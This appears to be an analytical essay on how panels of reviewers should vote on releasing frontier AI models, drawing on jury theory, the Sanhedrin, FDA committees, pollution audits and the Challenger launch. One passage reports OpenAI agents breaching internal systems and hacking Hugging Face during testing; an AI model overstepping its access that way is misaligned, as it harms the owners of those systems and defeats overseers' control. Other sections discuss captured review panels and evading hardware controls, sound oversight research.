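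The assessors all depend on OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week project in useful detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, but says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

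These limits affect c directly. If OpenAI's records omit an incident, every assessor who relies on them will miss it, however different their methods are. Conversations with employees are one of the few ways to learn of something the records leave out.

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) instead says evaluators should generally charge a fair market price. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also ruled out payment that depends on results. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined,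 and he thinks its role looks much like contract work. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

A ban on paying evaluators for good results doesn't stop them from favouring a developer to win the next contract. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this criticism of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. In Bak-Coleman's view, the standard can't stop an evaluator worrying about future access, and its employment check misses pending job offers. OpenAI's protocol for the new assessments does include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example of an evaluator who writes a favourable report in the hope of a job. The example shows how the incentive could work, but it isn't evidence that any of these four organisations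 has yielded to it.

Apollo's conduct so far is some evidence the other way. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen, who called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said that discussions were continuing. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would probably not have complained in public. But the dispute also shows that OpenAI controls the evidence. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Nightingale's view that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

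The publication terms are better than those OpenAI described in 2025, when it reviewed and approved what assessors published. OpenAI can now ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete findings.

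The announced terms give none of the four assessors a vote. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to the committee, so the assessors may influence the committee's veto over releases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such work "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. Giving each assessor a veto would not by itself make their errors independent. It would let them withhold approval until they had seen enough, which would help when they know evidence is missing, but not when they don't know it exists.

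### When everybody agrees

If reviewers can share a mistake, complete agreement may be a warning. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, analyses a striking rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases before 23 or 71 judges. If every judge voted to convict, the accused went free. Dewan supposes that, with probability λ, somebody who wants a conviction has captured the court, which then convicts unanimously whatever the truth. Otherwise the judges vote independently, and each is right with probability p. A vote that falls short of unanimity can come only from a free court. With k of n judges for conviction, it multiplies the odds of guilt by (p/(1 − p))^(2k−n). A unanimous vote multiplies them by

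$$\frac{(1-\lambda)p^n+\lambda}{(1-\lambda)(1-p)^n+\lambda}$$

As λ rises, this falls towards 1, which means no evidence. Above a certain value of λ, one dissent strengthens the case against the accused, because it shows that the court was free.

The same reasoning applies to a panel of five reviewing models. In the running example, a four-to-one vote for release multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 51. If the reviewers were certain to be independent, five yes votes would multiply the odds by about 1,800. But if there is more than a 1.1% chance that the panel would approve a model whether or not it is safe, five yes votes are weaker evidence of safety than a four-to-one vote. If that chance is 10%, five yes votes multiply the odds by only 6.3.

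Dewan's clean result requires a captured court whose verdict is unrelated to the truth. In the shared-error model, the shared verdict is as informative as one reviewer's, but the reversal still appears once c passes about 6%. When c is 10%, five yes votes multiply the odds of safety by 31, while four yes votes and a no multiply them by 51.

Gunn and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to police line-ups, among other cases, in *Too Good to Be True*. If there is a small chance that something about the line-up leads every witness to the same person, further matching identifications eventually lower confidence. Nelson (2016) notes in *Research reveals the problem with ‘overwhelming evidence’* that this happens only when there is a lot of prior uncertainty.

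That condition also matters for release panels. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a five-person panel is compromised and would approve anything, and one submission in ten is unsafe. After a unanimous yes, the chance that the panel is compromised rises to 17% if each honest reviewer refuses a safe model 10% of the time, and to 42% if each does so 30% of the time. Agreement is suspicious only to the extent that honest people would have disagreed, so there is no reason to worry when all five agree that the weights are on the right server.

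The shared fault must also produce complete agreement. A developer that had captured a panel and knew that unanimity looked bad could arrange a token dissenting vote. Dewan argues that this is harder than forcing a unanimous verdict, but it might be easy for a company that chooses its own reviewers. And if members discuss a model until they all agree, we can learn little from the final vote about whether they reached their views separately.

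Copying the Sanhedrin and blocking every model that all the reviewers approve would therefore be a mistake. With c at 10%, releasing on a four-to-one vote but not on five yes votes makes sense only if a false approval is between about 276 and 461 times as bad as a false refusal. Unanimity is more useful as a reason to check what the reviewers relied on, especially if it keeps happening. Five independent reviewers would all approve a safe model 59% of the time, so one unanimous vote is unremarkable. Ten unanimous votes in a row would happen only about 0.5% of the time, even if every model were safe.

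### Separate evidence, methods and money

Reducing c can be worth it even if each reviewer becomes less accurate. Suppose giving reviewers separate evidence cuts c from 0.1 to 0.02 but raises b from 0.2 to 0.3, because each reviewer sees less. The false approval rate of a panel of five that must agree unanimously still falls from 2.0% to 0.8%.

To have separate evidence, the five reviewers need more than copies of the company's report. Some could run their own tests, and others could draw their own samples from the raw logs. The developer shouldn't choose the samples, because any problem it left out would be hidden from everyone. Some evidence, such as the record of a training run, exists only inside the company, so the reviewers' evidence will never be completely separate.

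Knight and Leveson's students show that using separate people does not prevent shared mistakes if they find the same things difficult. A panel that combines tests of behaviour, analysis of the model's internals and interviews with staff is more likely to catch a danger that one method misses. The order of voting also matters. The Sanhedrin's junior judges voted first, before they could defer to their seniors, and reviewers could get much the same protection by writing down their verdicts before any discussion. Derek Abbott, one of Gunn's co-authors, told IFLScience that groups might do better to record dissent than to talk people out of it.

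The best evidence on funding comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than judgements about a frontier model.

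AI developers could pay into a similar pool, with somebody else assigning the reviewers. The pool would also need to be large enough that evaluators didn't all depend on the same few donors, since Bak-Coleman traces many of the evaluators' ties to the industry through billionaires and charitable foundations. Access is harder to separate from the developer than money is, because only the developer can provide it. A law or binding contract would have to guarantee the assigned reviewer access, even if their last report was unfavourable.

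## How the voting rule changes the votes

The program at Ben's bank votes yes if there is room on the disk, whether the rule requires two votes out of two or three out of five. But a person on a release panel can take into account the rule and how they expect the others to vote. The error rates so far were calculated as if each reviewer were deciding alone.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer challenged that assumption in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a paper about criminal juries. They showed that a unanimity requirement can lead juries to convict more innocent people than majority rule does, even if every juror wants the correct verdict. Releasing an AI model corresponds to convicting a defendant, because both require a unanimous vote. A safe model then corresponds to a guilty defendant and an unsafe model to an innocent one, so a false approval corresponds to convicting an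 innocent person.

### When one vote matters

Suppose Carla is one of six reviewers. Half of all submitted models are safe, and each reviewer has private evidence that is correct 70% of the time. Carla's evidence suggests that the model is unsafe. If she were deciding alone, she would put the chance that it is safe at 30% and refuse to approve it.

Under unanimity, though, her vote changes the result only if the other five all vote yes, because a single no blocks the release. She can therefore decide how to vote by assuming that the other five approved. If they voted according to their own evidence, five favourable findings against her one unfavourable finding would make the odds of safety about 30 to 1. A reviewer who cares equally about both errors should then vote yes, against her own evidence. Economists call a vote that decides the result pivotal, and they call this kind of reasoning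 pivotal voting.

But the other five can reason in the same way. If they all vote yes regardless of their evidence, their votes tell Carla nothing, and she should go back to trusting her own. The equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, lies in between. Reviewers with favourable evidence always vote yes, and those with unfavourable evidence vote yes with probability

$$\sigma=\frac{xp-(1-p)}{p-x(1-p)},\qquad x=\left(\frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{qp}\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}$$

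Here $n$ is the number of reviewers, $p$ is the chance that a reviewer's evidence is right, and $q$ is how sure a reviewer must be that a model is safe to want it released. If the formula gives a negative number, everyone votes honestly. With equal stakes ($q = 0.5$) and $p = 0.7$, σ is about 31% for three reviewers and 65% for six. Each reviewer then approves an unsafe model with probability $(1-p)+p\sigma$, and the panel's false approval rate is that probability raised to the power $n$.

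Each cell in the table gives the false approval rate, then the false refusal rate. The majority rules require two of three votes, four of six and seven of twelve. Honest voting is an equilibrium under these rules.

| Reviewers | Unanimity, honest votes | Unanimity, pivotal voting | Majority, honest votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% / 66% | **14% / 50%** | 22% / 22% |
| 6 | 0.07% / 88% | **19% / 48%** | 7.0% / 26% |
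| 12 | 0.00005% / 99% | **21% / 48%** | 3.9% / 12% |

Under unanimity, adding reviewers makes false approvals extremely rare if everyone votes honestly, but more common if each reviewer votes as though theirs is the deciding vote. With this pivotal voting, the rate of false approvals approaches about 23% on very large panels. Three reviewers still make fewer false approvals under unanimity than under majority rule, but six make more than twice as many as they would under majority rule.

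Pivotal voting lowers the six-person panel's overall error rate from 44% to 34%, because honest voting under unanimity would block so many safe models. Reviewers who vote this way partly offset the strictness of a rule that is too strict for their own goals. Majority rule would do much better, with an error rate of 16%.

### The assumptions, and the stakes

The result depends on a long list of assumptions:

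- The model is either safe or unsafe, and both are equally likely beforehand.
- Each reviewer has one private piece of evidence, which points to yes or no.
- The evidence is equally reliable for safe and unsafe models and for every reviewer, everybody knows how reliable it is, and the reviewers' errors are independent.
- All reviewers want the same thing and have the same threshold $q$.
- They vote once and at the same time, without talking and without abstaining.
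- A single no blocks the model for good.
- Everyone works out how the others will vote, and reviewers with the same kind of evidence follow the same strategy.

Theorists have relaxed some of these assumptions. Duggan and Martinelli's result about large juries, for example, allows for evidence of any strength, from faint doubt to near certainty. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen calls the theory an abstract model of incentives, not a claim about how people reason, and says it is not enough to justify abolishing unanimous verdicts.

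Equal stakes are the least plausible assumption for AI, since releasing a dangerous model may be far worse than delaying a safe one. Suppose reviewers want to be 90% sure that a model is safe before it is released. With three reviewers, pivotal voting disappears. A reviewer with an unfavourable finding votes no, because even two favourable findings from the others would make the model only 70% likely to be safe. With six, a reviewer with an unfavourable finding votes yes about 15% of the time, which raises false approvals only from 0.07% to 0.4%.

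Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) show in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* that when a rule requires a fixed number of yes votes, honest voting is rational only if that number is the best one for the group. The earlier panel of five, whose members refused 10% of safe models and approved 20% of unsafe ones, should therefore vote honestly under unanimity only if a false approval is at least about 461 times as bad as a false refusal. If it is 100 times as bad, a member who doubts the model is safe has reason to vote yes about 12% of the time, which makes false approvals about seven times as common as under honest voting.

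So a developer can't make a panel safer than its members want just by requiring more votes for approval. If members think the rule is too strict, they will approve more readily, which offsets some of the added strictness. Persuading them that a false approval would be very harmful may do more than requiring another signature.

The argument is also much weaker for a split-question panel. If Carla is the only reviewer who looked for hacking dangers, she learns little about what she found from the approvals of the biology and loss-of-control reviewers. On the five-hazard panel from the error calculations, honest voting under unanimity is rational once a false approval is more than about five times as bad as a false refusal.

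### Hung juries and discussion

Feddersen and Pesendorfer left out hung juries. According to Povilonis (2026), 49 American states require a unanimous jury to acquit as well as to convict in serious criminal cases, and a jury that can't agree is hung. The prosecution can usually try again. Real jurors also talk to each other before they vote.

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added these two features separately. With either one, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then avoids errors better than any other rule.

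The possibility of a hung jury gives a juror who has doubts more reason to vote honestly. If the other eleven want to convict, voting to acquit leads to a new trial instead of freeing somebody who is probably guilty. If the other eleven want to acquit, a vote to convict is no longer harmless, because it prevents the acquittal.

Refusing to release an AI model is often more like a hung jury than an acquittal, since the developer can come back with better safeguards or new evidence. But *A theory of hung juries and informative voting* (Kojima and Takagi, 2010) finds a serious limit to this defence. If jurors in the second trial know that the first jury hung, honest voting can't be an equilibrium under any voting rule, unless the evidence is exactly as reliable for guilty defendants as for innocent ones. Release reviewers would nearly always know about an earlier refusal, and they need to know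 to check whether the developer has answered the objection. There is also no reason to expect them to be exactly as good at recognising safe models as unsafe ones.

The second half of Coughlan's reply, about discussion, is more useful here. Carla had to guess what five yes votes would mean because she couldn't see the others' evidence. If all six share what they know, she doesn't have to guess. In the simplest case, where everybody is truthful and has the same threshold, the panel agrees before the vote and would reach the same decision under any voting rule.

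Reviewers with different thresholds may be less frank. A reviewer who tolerates very little risk has a reason to play down reassuring results, and one who is keen to release has a reason to play down alarming ones. In the experiment reported in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, subjects with openly different preferences could send each other a message before voting. They lied little on the whole, but the more sophisticated ones lied consistently. This is a little worrying for a panel of experts, but a reviewer can ask a colleague for the test log, whereas laboratory subjects can't check each other's claims.

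### Jury votes in the laboratory

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They asked groups of students to decide which of two jars had been chosen at random. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held the reverse. Each student privately saw the colour of one ball from the chosen jar, which indicated the correct jar 70% of the time. The researchers varied the group size (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity) and whether the group held a non-binding straw vote first.

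Under majority rule, most subjects voted for the colour they had seen, but under unanimity many did not. *Information Aggregation and Equilibrium Selection in Committees* (Ali, Goeree and colleagues, 2007) reports the figures for unanimity without a straw vote, which came from 48 students at Caltech. In the table, "yes" is the decision that needed every vote.

| | Three people | Predicted | Six people | Predicted |
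|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted yes against their own evidence | 36% | 31% | 48% | 65% |
| Group wrongly decided yes | 19% (12 of 63) | 14% | **3% (1 of 34)** | **19%** |
| Group wrongly decided no | 53% | 50% | 73% | 48% |

Individual subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicted, and they went against their own evidence more often in the larger groups. But the groups of six wrongly decided yes far less often than predicted, because small departures from the theory have a large effect when six people must all agree. Fewer subjects than expected voted against unfavourable evidence, and about 10% of those with favourable evidence voted no, although the theory predicted that none would.

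Pivotal voting still did harm. If six people vote independently at the rates in the experiment, they wrongly say yes about 5% of the time. That is well below the theory's 19%, but nearly 70 times the 0.07% expected from honest votes. The experiment suggests that unanimity still guards against false approvals, but much less than multiplying the error rates would imply.

The straw vote helped because most subjects used it to report honestly what they had seen, then took the result into account in their binding votes. When Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv later let groups chat freely, the choice of voting rule made much less difference.

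Ali and colleagues kept the same students together for 30 decisions and found almost no change in how honestly they voted. Under unanimity with simultaneous votes, 35% went against their evidence in groups of three and 52% in groups of six. The researchers didn't test whether the small differences between permanent and temporary groups were statistically significant.

Experimenters also give their subjects exact odds, which release reviewers never have. That difference may matter less than it seems, since subjects in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* still voted strategically when they weren't told how accurate their evidence was.

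Release reviewers who meet, share their test results and argue about them are closer to Coughlan's jurors. Other panels may be more like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's. An outside auditor, a government institute and a company's security team might each hold confidential material that they can't show the others, and vote separately. AI reviewers that run separately are in the same position, although a developer can leave the voting rule out of their instructions, which is impossible with people. The problem is small for a pair of approvers, like the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. With equal stakes and equally reliable evidence, a colleague's yes only cancels out an approver's own doubt, so the approver has no reason to vote yes despite that doubt.

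### Leaving the checking to others

Pivotal voting concerns how reviewers use their evidence, but the voting rule may also affect how hard they look for it. A reviewer who knows that four capable colleagues are examining the same model may skip a tedious test, thinking that one of them will probably run it.

When any reviewer can veto a release, each is strongly tempted, at least in theory, not to look hard for problems that any of the others could also find. Suppose each of five reviewers, when careful, misses the danger in an unsafe model 20% of the time. Under unanimity, one reviewer's careful work changes the outcome only if the other four all miss the danger, which happens 0.16% of the time. Under a three-of-five rule, it changes the outcome if exactly two of the other four miss the danger, which happens about 15% of the time.

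If all five reviewers relaxed until each missed half of the dangers, the panel would wrongly approve about 3% of unsafe models instead of 0.03%. Two careful reviewers would wrongly approve 4%, so the other three would have added very little. Reviewers would slacken only so far, because each one's work matters more as colleagues become less careful. Professional pride and the fear of having signed off on a disaster also discourage slackening.

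This is an argument from incentives, not a finding about release panels, and discussion can reverse its conclusion. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members are ready to decide. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, partly because a few impatient members can't end the discussion early. The effect depends on how the work is organised. One unsatisfied member can keep a group gathering evidence together, but reviewers who work apart and only send in votes can each hope that somebody else is being thorough.

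Assigning each test to a named person would help more than appealing to everyone's conscience. Two people could still run the most important tests separately, but each would have to report their own results instead of relying on the other's.

### Who votes first

The order of voting can change how people vote, though it doesn't change the votes in a database. Some of the best evidence comes from drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new medicines. Members used to vote in turn, but in 2007 the agency moved to simultaneous voting. According to *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018), the agency was concerned that members followed those who had voted before them.

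The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote then fell from about 45% to 26%, so some of the earlier unanimity had evidently come from the procedure. In a later version of the paper, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), Newham and Midjord estimate that around half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. On average, 9% of the votes cast in turn were of this kind. These estimates depend on a statistical model of the experts' private beliefs, which nobody can observe, but the fall in unanimity doesn't depend on that model. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) gives such herding as a reason to discount strong agreement among jurors.

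In theory, whether reviewers vote in turn or simultaneously shouldn't matter much under unanimity. A reviewer who votes last after hearing five yes votes knows that the others approved, while Carla could only suppose it, but in the simplest equilibrium both would vote the same way. In practice, people seem to respond more strongly to votes they have heard than to votes they imagine. When Ali and colleagues had temporary groups of six vote in turn, the groups wrongly decided yes 13% of the time, compared with 3% for simultaneous votes. They also made more correct yes decisions, 38% against 27%. The two sets of data came from different universities ten years apart, so the comparison is rough.

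Simultaneous voting may not be enough, because people can also influence each other by speaking. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined meetings from 1997 to 2005 at which an FDA panel on heart devices had a split vote. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once, so they don't seem to have merely followed earlier speakers. Perhaps the first speakers won over most of the room, and those at the end were left to disagree with an established majority.

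Even when junior members vote first, as they did in the Sanhedrin, people can still follow earlier votes, because the seniors hear the juniors' votes before casting their own.

### Writing first and talking afterwards

Having reviewers write down their votes before any discussion would prevent herding. But if those votes were binding, reviewers couldn't learn from each other before deciding, and like Carla, they would have to guess what the others knew.

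Under unanimity, the main benefit of discussion is that it can correct a mistaken no. The earlier panel of five blocks a safe model 41% of the time, and a single no vote accounts for 33 of those 41 percentage points. If the other reviewers can show the lone objector that the alarming result came from a faulty test, most of these refusals disappear. But they may also persuade a lone objector who is right to vote yes. The next table shows how the balance between these two effects changes the panel's error rates, assuming that discussion affects only votes of four to one.

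| What happens to a lone no | False approval | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| It always stands | 0.03% | 41% |
| Colleagues persuade 80% of mistaken dissenters and 10% of correct ones | **0.10%** | **15%** |
| Colleagues persuade every dissenter | 0.67% | 8.1% |

The last row, where the panel always wears down its last dissenter, is identical to a four-of-five rule. The middle row is better than either extreme for a wide range of costs, but it requires reviewers to give way to evidence much more often than to pressure. Juries may not do this. *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013), a blog post for trial lawyers, argues that very few criminal juries truly agree, even after long deliberation, and that some jurors just conform. The post is a weak source for the numbers, but it raises a practical problem with early votes. They can sort people into camps, although a secret ballot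 also lets dissenters discover that they have allies.

A release panel could get most of both benefits by making the first vote non-binding. Each reviewer would write down a view in private, the chair would reveal all the views at once, and the panel would then discuss them and hold a binding vote. Since the first vote isn't binding, Carla has no reason to vote as if hers would decide the outcome. She can record her doubts without blocking a model that her colleagues have good grounds to approve.

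Reviewers should give more than a yes or no in the first vote. Duggan and Martinelli point out that one straw vote can share everything jurors know only if their evidence is also just yes or no. Reviewers have degrees of doubt, so they should write down how likely they think serious harm is and which findings worry them most. A written estimate may also be easier to revise than a vote, because a reviewer can move from 10% to 4% without changing sides.

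For the binding vote, panel members should again write down their answers and reveal them at the same time. Anyone who has moved from no to yes should state what changed their mind, giving a reason that someone outside the panel can check, such as "The failed test used the wrong version of the model." If a member writes only "I was persuaded by the discussion," the chair should ask which point persuaded them before counting the vote.

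## What a single no can do

A veto is most valuable when one reviewer sees a fault that the others missed. Under majority rule, that reviewer has to persuade colleagues before the launch date, possibly within a few hours, while a unanimity rule lets them stop the release first and argue afterwards. On the split-question panel where only the cybersecurity reviewer could see the hacking danger, requiring unanimity instead of a majority cut the chance of a wrong release from 96% to 13%.

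A veto also lets people act on what they already know. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* makes this argument about military uses of AI research. Institutions produce plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments, but the people who write them can rarely stop a project. Researchers, universities, funders and procurement offices share the responsibility, so each can blame the others. An institution that turns down military money loses out to one that takes it. Institutions can also do the paperwork instead of changing the decision.

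The proposed remedy is a veto over transferring and deploying research, but not over doing or publishing it. Committees could use it only for reasons fixed in advance, such as surveillance that targets marginalised groups. Members would be protected from retaliation, and people from the affected communities would have binding votes.

In the proposal's small mathematical model, with default settings, a chain of six parties exercises only about 13% of the responsibility that a single accountable party would, and competing institutions settle at 15% of the maximum restraint. Adding a veto raises the first figure to 100% and the second to whatever level the rule demands. But the equations assume both improvements, so the model illustrates the problem without testing whether a veto would solve it. The paper acknowledges that hostile actors might capture a veto and calls for studies of real veto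 decisions.

The complaint applies to several arrangements at AI developers, where experts assess the danger and executives decide. Whether a veto would help depends partly on what happens after someone uses it.

### After a refusal

If Anna's transfer aborts, she still has £500 and Ben still has £100. Both banks know this state is acceptable because they were in it a moment earlier. Refusing to release a model, however, doesn't undo its training. The weights are still on the developer's servers, where staff can use them and thieves can try to steal them. Rival developers also carry on with their own models.

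An unreleased model can be very useful to the company that owns it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release one of its models, but its staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and work by AI agents. Nobody had vetoed that model's release, since Anthropic had built it as an experiment. However, a developer could use a vetoed model in the same way.

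*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate at both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even to train them at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) supports this, recounting how OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and hacked into Hugging Face.

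Refusing release mainly protects against what outsiders might do with a model. It protects much less against what the model might do inside the company, and it leaves only the developer with access to a very capable system. A reviewer who votes no should therefore specify whether they object to public release, internal use or further training.

### When a rival goes ahead

Competition can also make a refusal less effective. Anthropic's original policy gave the company a kind of veto over itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

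Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a separate explanation, it gave three further reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers.

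An executive quoted by Semafor put the argument about competition more bluntly, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Whether or not it did, a company can remove a veto it holds over itself whenever it wants.

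Some evidence suggests that rivals step in. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But the two companies were competing for one customer, and both already had models to sell.

Events in August suggest otherwise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic maintained that its models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. By 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI was planning a broad release soon, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to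 trusted testers. Anthropic had meanwhile updated its rival models to address customers' complaints. So a leading developer can hold back for a few weeks on its own, and can release only some of a model's abilities, although a few weeks' delay is much easier to bear than an indefinite refusal.

Competition can reduce the value of a veto. In the earlier example of five reviewers, where blocking a safe model cost £100 million, unanimity was better than a four-of-five rule only if an unsafe release would do more than about £46 billion of damage. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, and that a second release adds no further harm. A refusal then prevents only 30% of the expected damage, and the threshold rises to about £154 billion.

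This argument needs care because every developer can make it. If five companies each release a dangerous model because they expect the others to, all five predictions come true. Fortune (2026) quotes an insider who thinks companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, and presumably each company is thinking of a different competitor. The calculation also leaves out the value of delay. If a refusal keeps a hacking tool off the market for three months, software companies can use that time to fix the weaknesses it would exploit, even if a rival releases something similar afterwards.

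### What happens if nobody agrees

A veto preserves whatever happens by default. When every reviewer must approve a release, the model stays unreleased if anyone objects, so the most cautious reviewer decides. Requiring everyone to approve a new restriction gives the decision to the least cautious party, because the restriction doesn't take effect without their approval.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a built-in security processor that enforces internationally agreed rules, such as safety requirements for training large models. In their basic design, a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign any change to the rules. This stops a majority from writing a rule that cripples one country's chips. But Aarne and Petrie point out that it also means the most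 risk-tolerant approver determines how much risk the whole system accepts. Adding approvers generally makes this worse, since a larger group is more likely to include one with a very high tolerance for risk.

When approval must be unanimous, the outcome can depend on whether the approvers are asked to forbid something or to permit it. Suppose two approvers agree about how dangerous a certain kind of training is, but only one is willing to tolerate the risk. If both must sign a rule that forbids the training, the tolerant one refuses and the training continues. If both must sign a permit for the training, the cautious one refuses and it stops.

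| What everyone must sign | What happens if somebody refuses | Whose judgement prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | The model stays unreleased | The most cautious party's |
| **A new restriction on AI chips** | **The old rules stay in force** | **The most risk-tolerant party's** |
| Withdrawal of a released model | The model stays available | The most risk-tolerant party's |
| Renewal of the chips' permission to run | The chips lock | That of whoever minds a shutdown least |

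A panel can therefore be strict about public release while being lax about training and internal use. If only public release needs unanimous approval, and a developer's staff can use a model without a vote, a deadlock leaves the model in use inside the company.

The arrangement in the last row of the table also allows blackmail. Aarne and Petrie warn that if chips stop working unless every approver renews their permission, one approver could refuse to sign until the others made concessions. The danger is greatest if that approver has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because a refusal would then shut down only its rivals' chips. If a majority could extend the existing rules, no single approver would have this power, but with only three approvers, two could still combine against the third. Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that technology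 that might endanger everyone should proceed only with the consent of all the major parties. Some people might welcome the bargaining power if a state used it to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

Members of a release panel could use their vetoes to bargain for something else they want. A government might approve a model only after the developer promised to build a data centre in its country, or a department head might hold out for a larger budget. Unlike participants in a database commit, people sometimes gain by voting no, so a release panel should confine each veto to the hazard its holder is there to judge.

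### The night before Challenger

People can also talk a veto holder out of a justified no. The best-documented case is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident investigated in 1986. NASA's launch review was much like two-phase commit. Each contractor certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready, and the certificates passed up through several levels of management. Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket boosters, certified them on 9 January. Its certificate didn't mention the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, although hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights.

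On 27 January, the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (about −8°C) overnight. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been 53°F (about 12°C), and soot had leaked past them. Cold rubber is stiffer, so the engineers feared the rings would seal the joints too slowly.

That evening, Thiokol and NASA discussed the problem by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch either. George Hardy, an engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol's objection was therefore a veto in practice.

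Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch: Roger Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, and Arnold Thompson used a sketch of the joint. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke up. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

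The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger when asked. The managers pointed to earlier tests in which damaged O-rings had still sealed, but nobody ran a new test that night. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but Lund testified that he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't. When evidence is inconclusive, whoever has to prove their case loses, so shifting the burden of proof was enough to turn a no into a yes.

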